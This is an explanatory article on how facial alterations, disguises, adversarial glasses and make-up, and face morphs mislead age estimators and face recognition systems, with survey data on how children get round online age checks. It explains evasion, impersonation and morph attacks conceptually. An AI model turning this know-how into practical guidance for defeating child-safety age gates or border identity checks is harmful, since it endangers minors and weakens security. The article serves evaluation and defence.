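The children in one collection were three to nine years old, with clearly childlike head proportions that drawn-on stubble doesn't change. Without stubble, MiVOLO correctly judged 77% of them to be under 13. With stubble, it no longer judged 61% of that group to be under 13, and its age estimates rose by an average of 8.6 years. For this model, stubble often outweighed all the signs of a young child in the face, including its proportions.

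LLaVA-1.6 had a conversion rate of only 1.4% on the same collection. It may have given more weight to the proportions of the head, but it could also have relied on the child's skin or recognised the stubble as a drawing. An experimenter could test whether a model uses proportions by lengthening the lower face by the amount it normally grows between 13 and 17, while leaving the skin and hair unchanged.

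Across the seven models, stubble converted 19.2% of girls and 17.9% of boys in this collection. A person who saw stubble on a girl's face would probably assume it was paint and ignore it. Many of the models apparently treated it as evidence of age even when it didn't fit the rest of the face.

MiVOLO's internal features nevertheless contained information that could have prevented many of these errors. Sarridis and colleagues kept those features fixed and trained a small classifier on them, including a few altered photographs in the training set. When they used a training method designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues, the classifier correctly judged 93% of the children to be underage under the most damaging of the four alterations, compared with 59% after ordinary training on the same pictures.

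The training pictures contained the same kinds of drawing as the test pictures, so the classifier may have learned to ignore only these drawings. But it couldn't have succeeded unless MiVOLO's features still distinguished a child with stubble from somebody older. MiVOLO's original age estimates made little use of this difference.

### Smiles, glasses and accuracy on ordinary photographs

Expressions and glasses can also change an age estimate. Hanaoka and colleagues applied the algorithms to 1,688 frames from a one-minute video of a man. The estimates varied even while he kept almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They also tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A smile changes both features and spacing, so this test can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether smiling usually raises or lowers age estimates, because the video shows only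 one man.

The algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from US immigration offices. Large overestimates matter more for an age check than the average error, particularly when an operator asks for proof of age from anyone who appears to be under 25. The best of the 33 algorithms judged 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, and the worst judged 52.2%. For 14-year-olds, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 24.6%.

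NIST has since tested newer algorithms. An algorithm from the company Dermalog had the lowest such error rate, 1.7%, in the results of 15 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't give the ages this figure covers, so the figure may not be comparable with the earlier results for 17-year-olds.

General models can estimate children's ages fairly well. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Jain, Chandaliya and Sharma, 2025) reports an average error of 1.8 years for GPT-4o on two collections, one of children aged 6 to 17 and one of children who had undergone surgery. Guessing the same age for every child would give an average error of about 3 years if ages between 6 and 17 were equally common. But an error of 1.8 years is still large for a decision about a 16- or 17-year-old.

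Differences between the sexes may also indicate which cues algorithms use. In the NIST results, 30 of the 33 algorithms judged girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older more often than boys of the same ages. Girls' faces stop growing earlier, so an algorithm that relied on proportions might overestimate their ages more often. Make-up could have a similar effect if girls wore it more often in the photographs. NIST did not measure the effects of make-up, so its results can't separate these explanations.

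## How do covered, decorated or exchanged facial parts mislead identity checks?

Any face that the model classifies as an adult's can pass an age gate, whereas an identity check compares the face with one particular person's. People may try to mislead an identity check for two reasons. Someone banned from a service may want to avoid recognition, which researchers call evasion. Someone who wants to enter Anna's account needs the system to accept them as Anna, which is impersonation. Evasion is much easier, mostly because of the geometry of embeddings.

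The effect also depends on whether a change removes information or adds misleading information. A mask mainly hides part of the face, while a printed pattern or another person's eyes add new features for the network to respond to. Hiding parts usually helps only with evasion, because covering Beth's mouth doesn't make the rest of her face more like Anna's.

### Masks and sunglasses

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, a July 2020 report for NIST by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, describes a test of 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with digitally drawn masks. Even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered by masks*.

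That November, the same researchers tested newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*. Error rates had fallen by about a quarter on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. Some developers had cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten, according to a NIST announcement reproduced by beSpacific. Masks cover the same amount of the face whichever algorithm is used, so many of the older algorithms must have made poor use of what was still visible.

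A network can still match a masked face if it ignores the covered part. Suppose half the numbers in an embedding depend on the upper face and half on the lower face, with equal weight. Two photographs of Anna have a similarity of 0.8 in each half, so their overall similarity is 0.8. A mask reduces the similarity in the lower half to about 0 and the overall similarity to 0.4, below a threshold of 0.6. The match fails because the network treats the mask as part of Anna's face. A network that ignored the lower half would still get 0.8, but it would be worse at telling apart strangers with similar eyes.

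Pararajasingham (2026), in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification*, measured this trade-off with photographs of people in real masks and sunglasses. The networks compared each of these with an uncovered photograph. All of them started from the same general image encoder, and most then received further training on whole faces, on the region around the eyes, or on both. The table gives each network's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation:

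| Network | Masks | Sunglasses | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, encoder unchanged | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Whole face | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.941 |
| Eye region | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.888 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.943 |
| Both, learned weights | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The eye-region network did best with masks and worst with sunglasses, which cover most of what it had learned to use. The trained whole-face network lost about as much from sunglasses (0.050) as from masks (0.056), so neither the eyes nor the mouth seems essential. Learning how much weight to give each region didn't reliably help. When Pararajasingham replaced the learned weights with equal ones in the same network, the result for masked faces rose from 0.899 to 0.925.

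However, AUC is a poor guide for an operator because it covers every possible threshold. The eye-region network had the best AUC, but at a false match rate of 1%, which an operator might use, it accepted only 8.5% of the masked same-person pairs, the lowest share of the five networks. The whole-face network accepted 25.5%, and the network with learned weights accepted 31.9%. Neither ranking is secure, because the masked test contained only nine people and 47 same-person pairs. With 376 different-person pairs, a false match rate of 1% allows just three false matches, so a few people with similar eyes could have changed the order.

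In a further test with SFace, a ready-made face recognition network, a lack of alignment reduced performance more than masks did. When software first aligned the faces by five landmarks, SFace had an AUC of 0.999 on uncovered faces and 0.940 on masked ones. When it was given the other networks' crops without this alignment, its AUC on uncovered faces was 0.869.

About a third of the loss from masks in the aligned test came from one photograph. The test was meant to compare each of the 47 masked photographs with nine reference photographs. Nine comparisons failed because the software couldn't process a face, which corresponds to a single masked photograph. One failure among 47 same-person pairs lowers the AUC by about 0.02. In such a case the mask keeps the detector from finding a face, so the cues that the recogniser relies on most don't affect the result.

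Knowing whether a network favors spacing or features would not have predicted these results, because a mask hides both the mouth and every distance to it. A network can also respond strongly to a cue when it is visible and still work without it. So masks need not severely disrupt identity checks, even though Strehle and colleagues found that moving the mouth shifted embeddings more than any of their other edits.

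### Ordinary disguises

Most disguises leave the face uncovered. Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, asked 26 people to make themselves look unlike their own staff photograph, and then to look like two other people, one who already resembled them and one chosen at random from the same sex. The volunteers chose their own methods but could not wear hats, scarves or masks. The most successful disguises won £50.

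Thirty students who knew none of these people then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Evasion lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by 9. Another 30 students did no better overall, even though Noyes and Jenkins had warned them about the disguises. Friends and colleagues of the disguised people were right on almost all the impersonation pairs, but on only 87% of the evasion pairs.

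In *Seeing through disguise*, Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021) gave the same 156 pairs to a face recognition network. They set the similarity threshold at 0.46, which would accept about one in 1,000 different-person pairs from a standard collection. The network made no mistakes on undisguised faces and rejected every impersonator, but recognised only about half of the people who had disguised themselves to look different.

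Noyes and colleagues describe the evasion result as chance performance, which is a little harsh because a program that guessed would also have accepted half of the impersonators, and this one accepted none. The strict threshold partly explains the missed matches, since a lower one would have accepted at least as many of the evasion pairs, perhaps without accepting an impersonator.

Using more photographs of each person improved the network's accuracy, much as familiarity with a face improves people's. Noyes and colleagues replaced the embedding of the reference photograph with the average embedding of 20 ordinary photographs of the same person, which raised accuracy on evasion to 65%. But the network then made more mistakes with people who looked alike. Training it to separate each person from the others, again with 20 photographs each, raised accuracy on evasion to 71.5% without increasing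 those mistakes. Friends and colleagues still did much better, at 87%, though they had seen far more than 20 views of each face.

Noyes and Jenkins explain the difference between the two aims by noting that there are many more ways to stop looking like yourself than to look like a particular other person. With embeddings of 512 numbers, this imbalance is extreme. If a disguise moves Beth's embedding in a random direction until her similarity to her own photograph is only 0.45, her similarity to Anna, initially 0.10, will usually end up between −0.03 and 0.12. A chance similarity of 0.46 would be more than ten standard deviations above the average. Real disguises aren't random, and a wig like Anna's hair probably moves Beth somewhat closer to Anna, but it doesn't move her far enough.

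The volunteers used wigs, beards, new hairstyles and make-up, which barely change the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. Sensitivity to features therefore helps to explain why evasion worked, especially as hair is one of the features Abudarham and colleagues found critical. But the impersonators changed the same kinds of feature and failed, so a bias towards features can't explain why evasion worked and impersonation didn't.

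### Patterned glasses and calculated make-up

An impersonator has a better chance with a change designed to move the embedding towards the target. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed this in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) with patterns printed on the frames of glasses, which let some wearers avoid recognition and others pass as a chosen person. The position and shape of the wearers' eyes stayed the same. The networks in that study had to choose a name from a fixed list of people, which is generally easier to exploit than a comparison with a strict threshold.

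So small an area can have such an effect because the changes to its pixels can be chosen to add up. Suppose one number in an embedding is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of equal size but differing signs. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a patch covering 6% of the picture contains about 750 pixels. If each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically about √750, or 27, times the effect of one pixel. The total rises to 750 times that effect if every pixel changes in whichever direction increases the sum.

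When the changes to an image are small, real networks often behave roughly like a simple weighted sum, though they aren't one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It also shows why ordinary patterned glasses are unlikely to make a network mistake the wearer for somebody else.

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested make-up on 20 people in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*. A face recogniser identified them in 47.6% of video frames without make-up, 33.7% with randomly chosen make-up and 1.2% with make-up calculated to evade it. Random make-up therefore prevented fewer than a third of the identifications, while calculated make-up prevented nearly all of them. The recogniser missed people in more than half the frames even without make-up, so many of its successes may have been close to the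 threshold for a match. The experiment tested only evasion, so its results don't show how well make-up would work for impersonation.

A program that measured only the distances between facial parts would be unaffected by both kinds of make-up, provided that it still located the parts correctly. These attacks therefore confirm that recognisers respond to surface appearance. But knowing that a recogniser relies more on features than on their arrangement wouldn't let anyone predict that one pattern will work and another of the same size and colour will fail. That depends on the network's weights, and people might see no important difference between the two patterns.

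Face recognisers withstand ordinary coverings much better than patterns calculated to mislead them. SFace, a 2021 recogniser, had an AUC of 0.944 when people wore ordinary sunglasses. This is weak evidence that it would withstand a calculated pattern, because the sunglasses were not designed to push an embedding in a particular direction.

### Exchanged eyes and swapped faces

Pasting Anna's eyes into Beth's photograph leaves the spacing of Beth's features nearly unchanged. Rosemblaum and colleagues' results suggest that exchanging several critical features at once can prevent a match, but they don't show that the edited face would match the person who supplied the parts. Strehle and colleagues didn't compare their edited faces with the donors either.

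Exchanging a facial part could move a face's embedding towards the donor's without making the face match the donor. Suppose Anna and Beth are strangers whose embeddings have a similarity of 0, and putting Anna's eyes on Beth's face moves its embedding a third of the way along the straight line to Anna's. The edited face then has a similarity of 0.45 to Anna and 0.89 to Beth. At a threshold of 0.6, the system would still match it to Beth but not to Anna.

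A whole-face swap replaces all the inner features at once, usually leaving the hair and the outline of the head. Simple programs fit Anna's face to the positions of Beth's eyes, nose and mouth, so the result combines Anna's features with something closer to Beth's spacing. Many newer programs generate the face instead, and their developers use a face recognition network during training to measure how closely each result resembles the intended person. A swap of this kind can match Anna because its developers trained the program to produce a match. The program can exploit whatever cues the recogniser uses, so knowing whether the recogniser prefers spacing or features adds little to the prediction. (Deepfake detectors and liveness checks address a separate problem, whether the picture is genuine.)

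### Why a morph can match two people

A morph blends photographs of two people into one face. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that if an applicant gets a morph into a passport, both people may be able to travel on it. The risk is greatest where applicants supply their own photographs.

The traditional method changes both shape and texture. Software moves the landmarks of the two faces to positions between the originals, then mixes the colours. If Anna's pupils are 60 mm apart and Beth's are 64 mm apart, an equal blend puts them 62 mm apart. The outlines of the eyes and lips also fall between the two originals, and the skin, brows and shading of the two people overlap.

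The embeddings from the beginning show why the result can match both women. Anna's is (2, 1, 2) and Beth's is (−1, 2, 2). Their similarity is 0.44, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps them apart. The average of the two is (0.5, 1.5, 2), whose similarity to Anna is

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 2) / (3 × √6.5) = 6.5 / 7.65 = 0.85

The similarity to Beth is also 0.85, so a system with this threshold would accept the average as either woman. For any two embeddings of equal length whose similarity is *s*, each has a similarity to their average of

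√((1 + *s*) / 2)

Even for strangers, with *s* = 0, this gives 0.71. Unless two embeddings are identical, their average is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

A border gate compares the passport picture with a new photograph, and a morph is more likely to pass this check when the two people resemble each other. Suppose each woman's new photograph, Anna's and Beth's, has a similarity of 0.8 to her own genuine passport photograph, and the differences between old and new pictures are unrelated to the differences between the women. Each new photograph then has a similarity to the morph of 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68, and both women pass. For two strangers the similarity is 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, and both narrowly fail.

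A more accurate recogniser may make the problem worse. If it increases the similarity between photographs of the same person from 0.8 to 0.9, the strangers' morph scores 0.64 and passes. An operator who sets the threshold by the false match rate on ordinary photographs would have no reason to raise it.

Blending two pictures may not produce the exact average of their embeddings, because a network doesn't simply add up pixels. Some newer methods work directly with representations of identity. In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) used this approach to generate morphs that rival those made from landmarks.

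### Shape and texture in a morph

Morphs also offer one of the clearest tests of which cues commercial recognisers use. In Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), *Decoupling texture blending and shape warping in face morphing*, the researchers varied the two ingredients separately. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, report results for three commercial recognisers, each with a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the share of 560 pictures that matched both people, averaged over the recognisers:

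| | One person's shape | Shape halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| One person's texture | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Texture from both | 78.5% | 94.2% |

The top left figure, for unaltered photographs of one person, is eleven times the intended false match rate, so many of the pairs probably looked alike to begin with. Moving the shape halfway towards the other person made almost no difference when the texture stayed the same, but mixing the textures had a large effect even when the face kept one person's shape entirely. All three recognisers followed this pattern, with 2.1% to 4.5% of pictures matching both people when only the shape changed and 70.4% to 93.0% when only the texture changed.

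This result fits the work on critical features better, because eye colour and much of the appearance of the brows and lips belong to the texture. Concluding from Strehle and colleagues that recognisers rely mainly on spacing would have led to the opposite prediction. Shape still matters once the texture is ambiguous. Adding the intermediate shape reduced the share of morphs that failed to match both people from 21.5% to 5.8%.

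The comparison doesn't settle how much spacing alone matters, because shape here includes the outlines of the eyes and lips as well as the distances between them. Going halfway between two people may also change shape much less than texture. Still, these are differences between real people, unlike the exaggerated spacing in many psychology experiments.

Recognisers don't seem to need the finest texture details either. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) tested morphs on four modern recognisers. With one type of morph, 96.2% of the digital pictures matched both people, and 97.2% did after printing and scanning, which removes fine detail. The broad pattern of light and colour, together with the shape, must carry enough information to match both people.

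### How often morphs succeed

Acceptance rates depend heavily on the pictures. Across the other collections that Ferrara and Franco tested, the average share of digital morphs that matched both people ranged from 55.4% to 95.0%. The lowest figure came from 2,045 morphs compared with photographs taken under conditions like those at a border gate. They suggest that differences in lighting made these morphs less successful. This fits the example above, because poorer new photographs lower the similarity to both people. The collections also differed in how the morphs were made, so lighting may not fully explain the range in acceptance rates.

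NIST's *FATE MORPH* compares algorithms on the same morphs, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. It reports the share of morphs that match both people and the share of ordinary same-person pairs that an algorithm misses. NIST (2022) reported that one algorithm missed fewer than 1% of ordinary pairs but matched 24% of morphs to both people. Another matched only 11% of morphs to both people but missed 2.4% of ordinary pairs.

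In 2026, the most accurate recognisers are still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, leading developers' recognisers have come to miss far fewer matches on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs has improved little or not at all. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes somewhat more encouraging early research on recognisers, but adds that morphs are improving too.

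Separate programs can look for morphs. Some examine only the submitted photograph for traces of blending, and Ngan and Grother report that these often do very badly on types of morph they weren't trained on. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness and presents evidence that open vision-language models are somewhat sensitive to morphs without special training. Detectors that compare the submitted photograph with a trusted new one work more consistently across types of morph, probably because they can use differences in identity as well as traces of editing.

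One of the leading detectors that use a trusted photograph catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, according to NIST results that Biometric Update describes. Whether that is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If one application in 10,000 contained a morph, a million applications would include 100 morphs. The detector would catch about 72 of them and flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, or roughly 139 false alarms for each morph caught.

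An unusually low similarity score can also suggest a morph, since morphs tend to score lower than two ordinary photographs of the same person but higher than photographs of two strangers. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury and poor photographs can also lower the score. A score of 0.68 could mean that Anna's passport photograph contains part of Beth's face, or only that the photograph is nine years old.

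Identical twins pose a similar problem without any editing. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) shows two leading recognisers wrongly accepting photographs of twins as one person, with scores that fewer than one in a million different-person pairs would normally reach. Twins can share both features and spacing, so a recogniser won't separate them just by favouring one over the other. NIST hopes that solving the twins problem would also solve the morphing problem, and geometry gives this some support. If twins' embeddings had a similarity of 0.8, a recogniser would need a threshold above 0.8 to separate them. That threshold would also reject the average of two strangers' embeddings, which scores only 0.71 against each of them. However, ordinary photographs of the same person would have to score above the threshold too, even when taken years apart.

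## Do filters that protect minors fail because of the cues they use?

On present evidence, the cues these filters use account for only a small part of their failures. Beards, grey hair and make-up do mislead age estimators, but most children who get around age checks do so by entering a false date of birth, borrowing an account or choosing a site that doesn't check. Facial cues matter more once a service has closed those routes. They also matter when nobody is trying to deceive an estimator, for example when officials use one to judge the age of a teenager without identity documents.

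Three kinds of filter judge age from faces. Age gates keep minors out of a service or part of it, filters in image generators block certain requests about people who look underage, and classifiers help investigators find images of child sexual abuse. Nearly all the public evidence concerns age gates.

### How an age gate uses a face

Britain has unusually full records of age checks because its communications regulator, Ofcom, can order companies to answer questions. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 pornography, social media and dating services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. These services aren't a representative sample, but their answers show how the checks work in practice.

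Facial age estimation was the most common method, offered by 29 of the services. Software estimates the user's age from a camera image, and the service compares the estimate with a limit. Just under two-thirds of these services set the limit between 20 and 25, most often at 21. The years above 18 are a buffer against errors, and Ofcom calls the higher limit a challenge age. Users whose estimate falls below it can often prove their age another way, such as with a passport or a credit card.

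Most services don't routinely repeat the age check, so a single wrong estimate may admit a child for as long as the account lasts. An adult who passes can also hand the account to a child.

### The routes children report

In September and October 2025, the not-for-profit organisation Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that 32% of the children had got round an age check within the previous two months:

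| What the children had done | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Entered a false birthday | 13% |
| Used someone else's login | 9% |
| Used someone else's device | 8% |
| Used a VPN, which can disguise a user's location | 7% |
| Used someone else's ID | 6% |
| Used a random photo to pass a facial age check | 3% |

None of these routes requires an age estimator to get the child's age wrong from their face. When a child submits a photo of an adult, the estimator may correctly estimate the age of the person in the photo, and the check fails because it accepts photos.

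The figure for photos is low partly because only about 20% of the children had taken a facial age check (53% had recently needed to prove their age, and 37% of those did so with their face). If the 3% who used a photo all belong to this group, roughly 15% of the group tried to pass the check with a photo.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, disputes that the survey shows a weakness in the industry's technology. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a service which only asks for a birthday has no real age check to defeat, and compares borrowed logins and devices to an adult buying age-restricted goods for a child. The survey gives this some support, since 26% of parents had allowed their child to bypass a check and 17% had actively helped. The association has an obvious interest in this reading, but it is right that better age estimation would not stop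 a child from entering a false birthday on a site that does not analyze faces.

A larger survey for the British government supports the same conclusion. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, and 39% had at some time got round an age check, including simple tick boxes. Of all the children surveyed, 24% had done so by pretending to be someone else. Of these, 45% reported giving a false date of birth and 6% using altered images or disguises to look older.

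That 6% amounts to about 1.4% of all the children. Only 26% had ever encountered a facial age check, so disguises and altered images may have helped about one in 18 of that group. The figure is rough because many children declined to describe their method, and some may have altered a document rather than a face.

Ofcom's survey asked only about stronger checks, such as facial scans, photo ID and credit cards. Among children aged 13 to 17, 16% said they knew how to get round these checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. The true figures could be higher, because children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher. But many don't need to get round a strong check. In the government's survey, 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check, and Ofcom found no age checks on almost half of the pornography services that children visited.

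### One drawn moustache

The best-known case of a child fooling an age estimator rests on one parent's account. A mother told Internet Matters that she caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face, and that the age check then verified him as 15. The story spread widely, under headlines such as Gioino's *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (2026).

The boy might have passed the check without the moustache, but we can't tell because his mother's account doesn't include an estimate for his bare face. Another 12-year-old boy told a focus group that the age check on the games platform Roblox had put him at 15, and he mentioned no disguise. If the estimates for a 12-year-old average 12 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, about 16% will be 15 or higher.

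Tests by Sarridis and colleagues give another reason for doubt. A drawn moustache changed age estimates by only 0.1 years on average, much less than stubble did. It even lowered the average estimate from MiVOLO, the model most affected by stubble, on two of the three photo collections. A different estimator might still have responded strongly to this particular moustache.

Internet Matters says that participants reported drawn facial hair working in "multiple instances". AVPA asked the organisation and learned that all the reports came from the focus groups, which had 44 participants in total. The survey figures therefore don't measure how common the trick is. It probably works sometimes, since some models respond to drawn features, but nobody has measured how often on a real platform.

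### What a buffer age can absorb

A buffer reduces errors whatever their cause, though it is designed mainly for ordinary errors. Suppose a 16-year-old's estimates average 16.5 years and follow the same bell curve as in the earlier make-up example, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The 16-year-old would pass a limit of 18 about 31% of the time, but a limit of 25 only 0.2% of the time.

An alteration that raises the average estimate uses up some of the buffer. The next table adds 2.9 years, the average effect of drawn stubble in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, and 7.7 years, the average effect of a beard, grey hair, make-up and wrinkles together in those by Shen and colleagues. The last two columns show how often adults would have to prove their age in another way, if their estimates average their true age and vary by the same amount. All the percentages are illustrative:

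| Limit | 16-year-old passes, no alteration | Passes, +2.9 years | Passes, +7.7 years | 20-year-old needs other proof | 25-year-old needs other proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 68% | 98% | 25% | 1% |
| 21 | 7% | 30% | 86% | 63% | 9% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 3% | 39% | 95% | 50% |

A limit of 25 almost eliminates ordinary errors and still stops most 16-year-olds with stubble. But it is only seven years above the legal limit of 18, and the four alterations together add slightly more than that to the estimated age. A 16-year-old with all four would therefore pass a limit of 25 slightly more often than a bare-faced 16-year-old would pass a limit of 18. The most common limit, 21, gives fairly little protection even against stubble.

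With a limit of 25, nearly every 20-year-old in the example has to prove their age with a document or some other method, although the law allows them in. This is a nuisance for people who have a passport or credit card, and may exclude those who have neither or don't want to give those details to a pornography site. A service can reduce the harm by offering several methods and a way to appeal. Only six of the services that Ofcom questioned could say how many appeals they had upheld.

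The bell curve also underestimates how often large errors occur. If age estimates for 17-year-olds averaged 17 with the same spread, only 0.4% would be 25 or higher. In the NIST tests, the best algorithm estimated that 1.9% of 17-year-olds were at least 25, and the worst did so for more than half. A buffer that suits one algorithm may be far too small for another, so the operator needs to know how the chosen algorithm performs on teenagers.

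Repeated attempts also weaken a buffer. If attempts were independent, a child with a 7% chance of passing each time would have about a 30% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to repeat its errors on the same face. This risk is why some services limit retries or withdraw a method after repeated failures.

Two pornography services told Ofcom that some of their suppliers' estimators use no challenge age. One of these estimators only reports whether someone meets the legal age limit. It can still have a margin for error if the supplier sets it to pass people only on strong evidence. Ofcom would accept a safeguard that is as effective as a challenge age, but expects the service to demonstrate that it is.

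### Liveness detection and disguises

The industry's main reply to reports of children fooling the checks is that a good system uses liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. AVPA says a drawn moustache or a cartoon character should not defeat a credible system, and blames poor implementation when one does.

The argument is convincing for the cartoon character but weaker for the moustache. A boy with a drawn moustache is a real person in front of the camera, so a test for photos, screens and masks would probably let him through. To stop him, the supplier must also train the software to recognise disguises or make the age estimator ignore them. Ricardo Amper, whose company Incode sells such systems, told Gioino that age checks need training against fraud to recognise an altered face as well as a replayed video. This defence is more relevant, but Amper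 gave no figures for how well it works.

Liveness detection is better suited to the photos in the Internet Matters survey. A 13-year-old Australian told the BBC that she got past Snapchat's age check with a photo of her mother. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* reports that k-ID, one of Snapchat's suppliers, called this "extremely improbable" because its software detects still images. Robin Tombs, chief executive of the age-check company Yoti, added that the first level of a standard certification test requires software to detect every photo attack. Neither reply rules out the girl's account, since passing a certification test doesn't guarantee that software will catch every photo in real use.

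Of the 29 services that used facial age estimation, 25 told Ofcom that they used liveness detection, two described video selfies, which serve a similar purpose, and two were still considering liveness detection. Biometric Update reported that AVS Group's age checks lacked liveness detection, which contributed to a British fine that started at £1 million.

### Retraining the estimator

The small classifier that Sarridis and colleagues trained on MiVOLO's features is a defence aimed at the cues themselves. They trained one for each of their seven models and included altered pictures of children, equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage examples.

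When only 1% of the training pictures were altered, they had little influence on ordinary training. A method called BPA groups the training pictures by their features and adjusts the weight of each group, so that the few pictures that contradict a misleading pattern count for more. In all seven models, BPA raised the share of children correctly judged underage under the most damaging alteration, to between 89% and 96%. With MiVOLO's features, adding stubble changed the classification of 34% of children from underage to adult after ordinary training, but only 4% after BPA.

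Ordinary training worked better with more altered pictures in the training data. With MiVOLO's features, the share correctly judged under the worst alteration was 59% with 1% altered pictures, 74% with 5% and 81% with 10%. Another method, designed to protect the worst-affected group, stayed at about 71% throughout. An operator can't assume that every technique for reducing bias will work with every model.

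Both measures of success cover only children, which is a serious gap. A classifier that became more likely to label anyone underage would score better on them while misclassifying more adults. Sarridis and colleagues also added altered pictures only to the underage group, so the classifier could have learned that drawn stubble is itself a sign of childhood. That would help with the same drawings but not necessarily with a realistic false beard. A fuller test would also report how often the classifier labels adults as underage.

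The alterations also affected some groups more than others. In one collection, drawn stubble converted 24.0% of Indian children, 23.7% of Black children and 13.9% of East Asian children across the original models. A buffer just large enough for one group may therefore be too small for another. Better training data might help, but it is hard to obtain. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), examines gaps in the data for training and testing age checks, focusing on facial age estimation.

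A service can also combine the face with other evidence, such as an account's activity and contacts, which might reveal that a supposed adult is a child. Sarridis and colleagues tested the estimators alone, so their results don't show whether the errors would persist in a combined system. However, Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* points out that a service can infer age from behaviour only after a child has signed up and used it for some time.

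### Image generators that refuse

Companies that run image generators block certain requests involving minors, especially sexual ones. A filter can examine the written request, an uploaded photograph or the finished picture. If the request doesn't state an age, the filter has to rely on whether someone in the picture looks underage. Companies publish little about how filters determine this, so outsiders mostly see only which requests fail.

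Shen and colleagues came across such a pattern by accident when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to add beards to their photographs. The edit failed for 19 of the 168 minors (11%) but only 3 of the 161 adults (2%). Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times, although Shen and colleagues write at one point that failures didn't seem to depend on age.

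They interpret the pattern as the editor refusing to alter people who looked like minors. This is plausible, though they also counted an edit as failed if the result contained no detectable face. Failures also depended on the request. Only three edits failed when they asked for grey hair, so the editor evidently didn't reject every photograph of someone who looked young.

The 11% doesn't measure how well the filter protects minors. Adding a beard to a teenager's photograph is usually harmless, so a well-designed filter might allow it while blocking a sexual request about the same person. The failures also don't show whether the editor relied on the proportions of the face, the skin or something else. If the three failed edits of adults were refusals, they suggest that the filter occasionally blocks harmless edits to photographs of young adults too.

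### Finding images of abuse

Investigators may have to search large collections of files for images of child sexual abuse. They can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, without judging age. For new images, a classifier can estimate whether a picture shows a child and help investigators decide which files to examine first. This can help them find victims sooner and reduce how much disturbing material they have to view.

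Published accuracy figures for age estimation, such as GPT-4o's average error of 1.8 years with children, come mainly from ordinary photographs, because the law tightly restricts access to illegal images. Accuracy may be lower in real cases, where image quality varies and faces may be partly covered. Any age estimator has less information to use when a face is covered, so a low score can't establish that no child is in the image.

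The two kinds of error also have different consequences here than at an age gate. Wrongly flagging an adult wastes an investigator's time, but missing a child may leave that child in danger, so it makes sense to flag young-looking adults and have people review the results.

### A child taken for an adult at the border

When an online age gate mistakes a child for an adult, the child usually gets the access they wanted, but at a border the same mistake can deprive a child of protection. Ars Technica's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers' faces for age checks* (2026) reports that Britain plans to use facial age estimation from 2027 to help determine the ages of asylum seekers, many of whom have no documents. If officials classify a child as an adult, they can place the child in adult-only detention.

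Journalists from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, working with *The Independent*, obtained an internal government report on tests of the technology. It shows that the systems regularly mistook children for adults. The tests also showed apparent bias affecting the largest group of migrants whose ages officials assessed in 2025.

Facial cues could cause such mistakes without any deception. A 16-year-old may have a beard and no reason to expect that it could affect their legal status. In tests by Shen and colleagues, generated beards raised age estimates by an average of 3.6 years. If a real beard had the same effect, the 16-year-old in the buffer example would have a 76% chance of being judged 18 or over, compared with 31% without the beard. The effect of a real beard might be smaller.

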